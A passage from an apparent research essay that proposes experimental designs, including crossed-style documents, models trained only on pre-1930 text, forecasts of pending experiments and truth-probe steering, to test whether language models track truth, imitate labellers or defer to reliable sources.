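Ravfogel and colleagues point out that ordinary text confounds truth with style, topic and frequency. An experimenter can separate truth from style by writing pairs of documents that contradict each other, one in the style of an encyclopedia entry and the other in the style of a badly spelled forum post. The encyclopedia entry is right in ordinary pairs, and the forum post in crossed pairs.

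Suppose the question in each pair is which of two invented towns is older. Tax rolls and gravestone inscriptions, written in a neutral style, show which town was settled first. Without such evidence, even a perfect truth-tracker would have to guess. The labellers always answer with the town nearer the coast, which is correct for half the pairs of each kind. Fine-tuning includes their answers about some towns, and the model is tested on others.

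The imitation account predicts that the model will name the coastal town in either style. The source-reliability account predicts that it will follow the encyclopedia entry, and the truth-tracking account predicts that it will follow the tax rolls. The result could also be a mixture. If the model named the older town in 90% of ordinary pairs and 40% of crossed ones, its average would be 65%, which is 15 points above guessing. The researchers could attribute those 15 points to truth, but moving the true claim from one style to the other would change the score by 50 points.

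There is already some evidence that style matters. Krestnikov cites 2024 work by Li and colleagues in which models that had learned conflicting claims favoured formal, well-presented text. But extra punctuation had little effect on most of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested, so a small change of style might have no detectable effect.

The main confound is that misspelled text may be harder to learn from. The model might favour the encyclopedia entry because it had learned less from the forum post, not because it treated encyclopedias as more reliable. To check, the researchers could have it continue an unfinished forum post about the same towns. If it named the older town in the post but the other town in an ordinary answer, it must have learned both claims. They could also repeat the experiment with posts that are informal but correctly spelled.

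### Models that stop before a discovery

Invented worlds are simpler than the real one. A more realistic test would take a model trained only on text from before a discovery and ask it to rank competing claims, including the one scientists later confirmed.

Continental drift would be a good case. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined, citing matching coastlines, rocks and fossils. Most English-speaking geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. The training text of a model with a 1930 cutoff would include both the evidence and the rejections. The truth-tracking account predicts that the model would rank drift above fixed continents if that evidence was strong enough. The imitation and source-reliability accounts both predict the reverse, since most experts and the people who relied on them rejected drift, so this case can't separate those two accounts.

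Such models exist. Evans, in *Vintage Large Language Models*, calls a model "vintage" if it was trained on text up to a particular date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, described the largest they knew of. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained another, TypewriterLM, and surveyed earlier ones, including the Ranke-4B family. The model card for *GPT-1905* describes a model trained on text that ends just before Einstein published special relativity.

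| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.29 billion | About 40 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B family | Various dates, 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

Nobody appears to have published a test in which one of these models ranks a later-confirmed claim against its rivals. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether talkie could arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter and the Turing machine, but report no results. Zhang describes a harder test by the independent researcher Michael Hla, who trained a model, Machina Mirabilis, on text from before 1900. Hla described phenomena to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, hoping it would produce the physics that explains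 them. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon, but it mostly failed and reused phrases from old texts.

Ranking hypotheses is easier than inventing them, and it suits these models better. *Chronologic* (2026) found that talkie's instruction-tuned version was not especially strong at writing its own answers and struggled even with complicated fill-in-the-blank questions. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) used a suitable method on modern papers. It gave a model the background to a research question and measured how surprising each of 16 hypotheses was to the model, one at a time. Only one hypothesis was correct, so random guessing would pick it 6.25% of the time.

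Familiar phrases are also less surprising, whether or not they are true. For a historical test, it would be better to score each hypothesis $h$ by how much the evidence $E$ raises its probability:

$$\log P(h\mid E)-\log P(h)$$

The rivals should include some that were just as unorthodox as the winner but later failed. Otherwise, a model could do well just by favouring unorthodox ideas.

The most serious confound is leakage, where later text gets into the training data through wrong dates or modern introductions to old books. Levine and colleagues report that information about the United Nations and the division of Germany got into talkie despite their filtering. Fine-tuning can add more modern information, since they used current Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to write conversations for it. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this by allowing only answers made from words in an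 old source passage, plus a short list of function words. It would be safest to test the base model, before any fine-tuning.

Luo and colleagues also measured models' surprisal, or how improbable the models rated a text, for 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Historical models had higher surprisal for events after their cutoff, while a modern model's surprisal stayed comparatively steady. This is a useful check on the whole corpus, but it can miss a few leaked pages about one discovery. It also locates the cutoff only roughly. In *Lüshi-1840* (2026), surprisal for a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840 rose gradually, starting before 1840, because most of the court chronicles in its training text ended in 1820. Models with other cutoffs showed a similar rise.

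The available models are also weak. On a set of difficult school science questions, Luo and colleagues' base model scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%, compared with 51.6% for a modern model with only 4 billion parameters. A model this weak might fail to rank continental drift correctly because it can't follow the argument, so researchers should also test it on disputes that scientists had settled before its cutoff. If it can't rank the competing explanations in those disputes when given the evidence, its failure on drift is little evidence about whether it tracks truth.

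A strong modern model could be used instead, but what it has learned about the discovery would have to be removed. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, warn that telling a model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. Training it to forget doesn't guarantee removal either. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) used that approach but notes that the result may differ from a model trained without the knowledge.

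A series of models with successive training cutoffs would give more information than one model. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes 13 models of scientific text, each trained from scratch on documents up to the end of a different year from 2013 to 2025. These models fill in missing words rather than hold conversations, but researchers could still compare their ratings of a claim from year to year. The rating should rise when expert opinion changes if the source-reliability account is correct, or when the evidence appears, which may be earlier, if the truth-tracking account is correct.

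### Claims settled after training ended

Training data can't contain the outcome of an experiment if nobody knows it when training ends. Researchers could collect 400 yes-or-no claims about experiments in progress, record what the model and a panel of experts each expect, and then wait for the results.

Suppose the expert majority turns out to be right about 70% of the claims. The claims on which the model disagreed with the majority are the informative ones, because exactly one side is right about each. A model that copied the majority but made occasional random errors would be right in about 30% of the disagreements. With 80 disagreements, the sampling error would be about 5 points, so a score of 45% would be good evidence that the model had information the majority lacked. Looking only at the claims the majority got wrong would be misleading, since a model that always contradicted the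 majority would get all of them right.

The source-reliability account predicts that the model will follow the experts and score about 30% where it differs from them. The truth-tracking account predicts a higher score. The imitation account predicts that the model will share its labellers' expectations, so the researchers should record those too.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2025) reports that, on a related task, models predicted the outcomes of experiments better than specialists did, and that a model tuned on neuroscience papers did better still. But a model could beat individual experts without tracking truth, by pooling many specialists' views, as in Evans's weighted vote. This is the main confound in the design, so the fair comparison is with the best weighted combination of expert forecasts, which may do better than a simple majority.

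A test of what pretraining teaches a model should also separate that knowledge from any papers supplied later, because supplied papers can affect the results. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) tested theories generated using knowledge up to June 2025 by checking their predictions against papers from the next six months. The later evidence supported 61% of the predictions from theories that drew on supplied papers, but only 34% of those from theories that a model produced from memory.

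*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) showed models up to 16 experimental results that bore on a hypothesis, such as whether a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a certain type of cell. It used measures that separate the effect of the evidence from the model's starting belief. The change in the odds is a simple example. Going from a probability of 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies the odds by four, and so does going from 0.5 to 0.8.

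The date when training ended can be uncertain. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) notes that Qwen3's developers have not published that date. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1, whose data ends in December 2023, on entries from 2024 onwards. Recording the forecasts before the experiments finish would be safer still.

### Pushing on an internal truth signal

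The designs so far test only the model's answers. Researchers could also test whether the signal detected by a truth probe helps determine which new claims a model accepts. They would train a probe on facts that are undisputed in the training text, then leave it unchanged. They would then show the model a new claim, such as that an invented river floods every April. As the model processed the claim, they would push its activations by the same amount towards "true", towards "false", or in a random direction.

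The experimenters would then remove the push and ask the model a question that depends on the claim without mentioning it, such as whether a farmer should store grain beside the river in spring. If the signal affects whether the model accepts the claim, pushing towards "true" should make the model use the claim more often. Marks and Tegmark's pushes changed whether a model labelled statements as true, which is a more direct effect and could happen without the model accepting them.

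If the truth-tracking account is right, the push should work whoever states the claim. If the imitation account is right, it should work no better than a push along a direction that marks what the labellers would approve of. If the source-reliability account is right, the truth signal should have little effect once researchers hold fixed the direction that separates reliable sources from unreliable ones.

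A push towards "true" may simply make the model more agreeable. For example, it might raise the model's use of the flooding claim from 40% to 70%, but also raise its use of the negation from 50% to 80% when the model reads that instead. The model would then be accepting whatever it reads. A truth signal could have the same effect, since the researchers pushed both claims towards "true", so they also need to test statements that the model read without a push. If the model agrees with those more often too, the effect is general agreeableness.

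Even a clean result would show only that the model uses the signal, not that the signal follows the facts. Combining this design with the invented bells would address both questions. If a model gave the true pitch of 90% of the southern bells that the labellers got wrong, the researchers could remove the signal and test the model again. A fall to 10% would mean that the model had gone back to the colour rule, while a fall to 50% would suggest that removing the signal had damaged its ability to answer at all. The researchers could check this against the bells that the labellers got right, where the score should stay near 90% in the first case but fall in the second.

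### Predictions, and results that would settle little

| Design | Imitation account | Source-reliability account | Truth-tracking account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bells | The labellers' colour rule in both regions | The true pitch in the north, the colour rule in the south | The true pitch in both regions |
| Truth in an unreliable style | The coastal town | The town named in the encyclopedia style | The town that the tax rolls show is older |
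| Text from before a discovery | The view that labellers of the time would accept | The view of leading experts of the time | The later-confirmed claim, if the text contains enough evidence |
| Claims settled after training | The labellers' expectations | The experts' forecast, with about 30% right where the model differs | More than 30% right where the model differs from the best expert forecast |
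| Pushing on a truth signal | No more effect than pushing towards labeller approval | Little effect once source reliability is fixed | Greater use of the claim, whoever states it |

The 30% in the table assumes that the forecast used for comparison is right 70% of the time.

Some results would leave the question open. Suppose the model gives the true pitch of southern bells when pitch depends on weight alone, but only guesses when it depends on a combination of weight, thickness and age. On the truth-tracking account, the model may have been too small to learn the harder law. But a model with no sensitivity to truth might also learn the simple law because it was simple. If larger models also learned the harder laws, limited capacity would be the better explanation. A more demanding test would make the labellers' rule simpler than the true one, so that a bias towards simple rules would favour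 the labellers' rule.

A historical model's failure can be equally hard to interpret. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that Einstein had too little observational data to derive general relativity by generalising from it. If so, even a model that made good use of all the available evidence might not rank general relativity first. Researchers should prefer to test models on discoveries for which much of the evidence was already in print, and ask historians who haven't seen the model's answers to confirm that it was.

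If a commercial model forecast well, its success might come from training on results checked by a program rather than from imitation training. Testing the base model as well would help, though its pretraining data may include text written by models already trained on such results.

The answer could also depend on how much evidence there is. In the bell experiment, researchers could vary the number of southern logbooks while keeping the chronicles the same. A model might follow the chronicles when logbooks were rare and the true law when logbooks were common. That result would count against any account meant to cover every case. Researchers would then learn more by measuring how much evidence it takes to change the model's answer.
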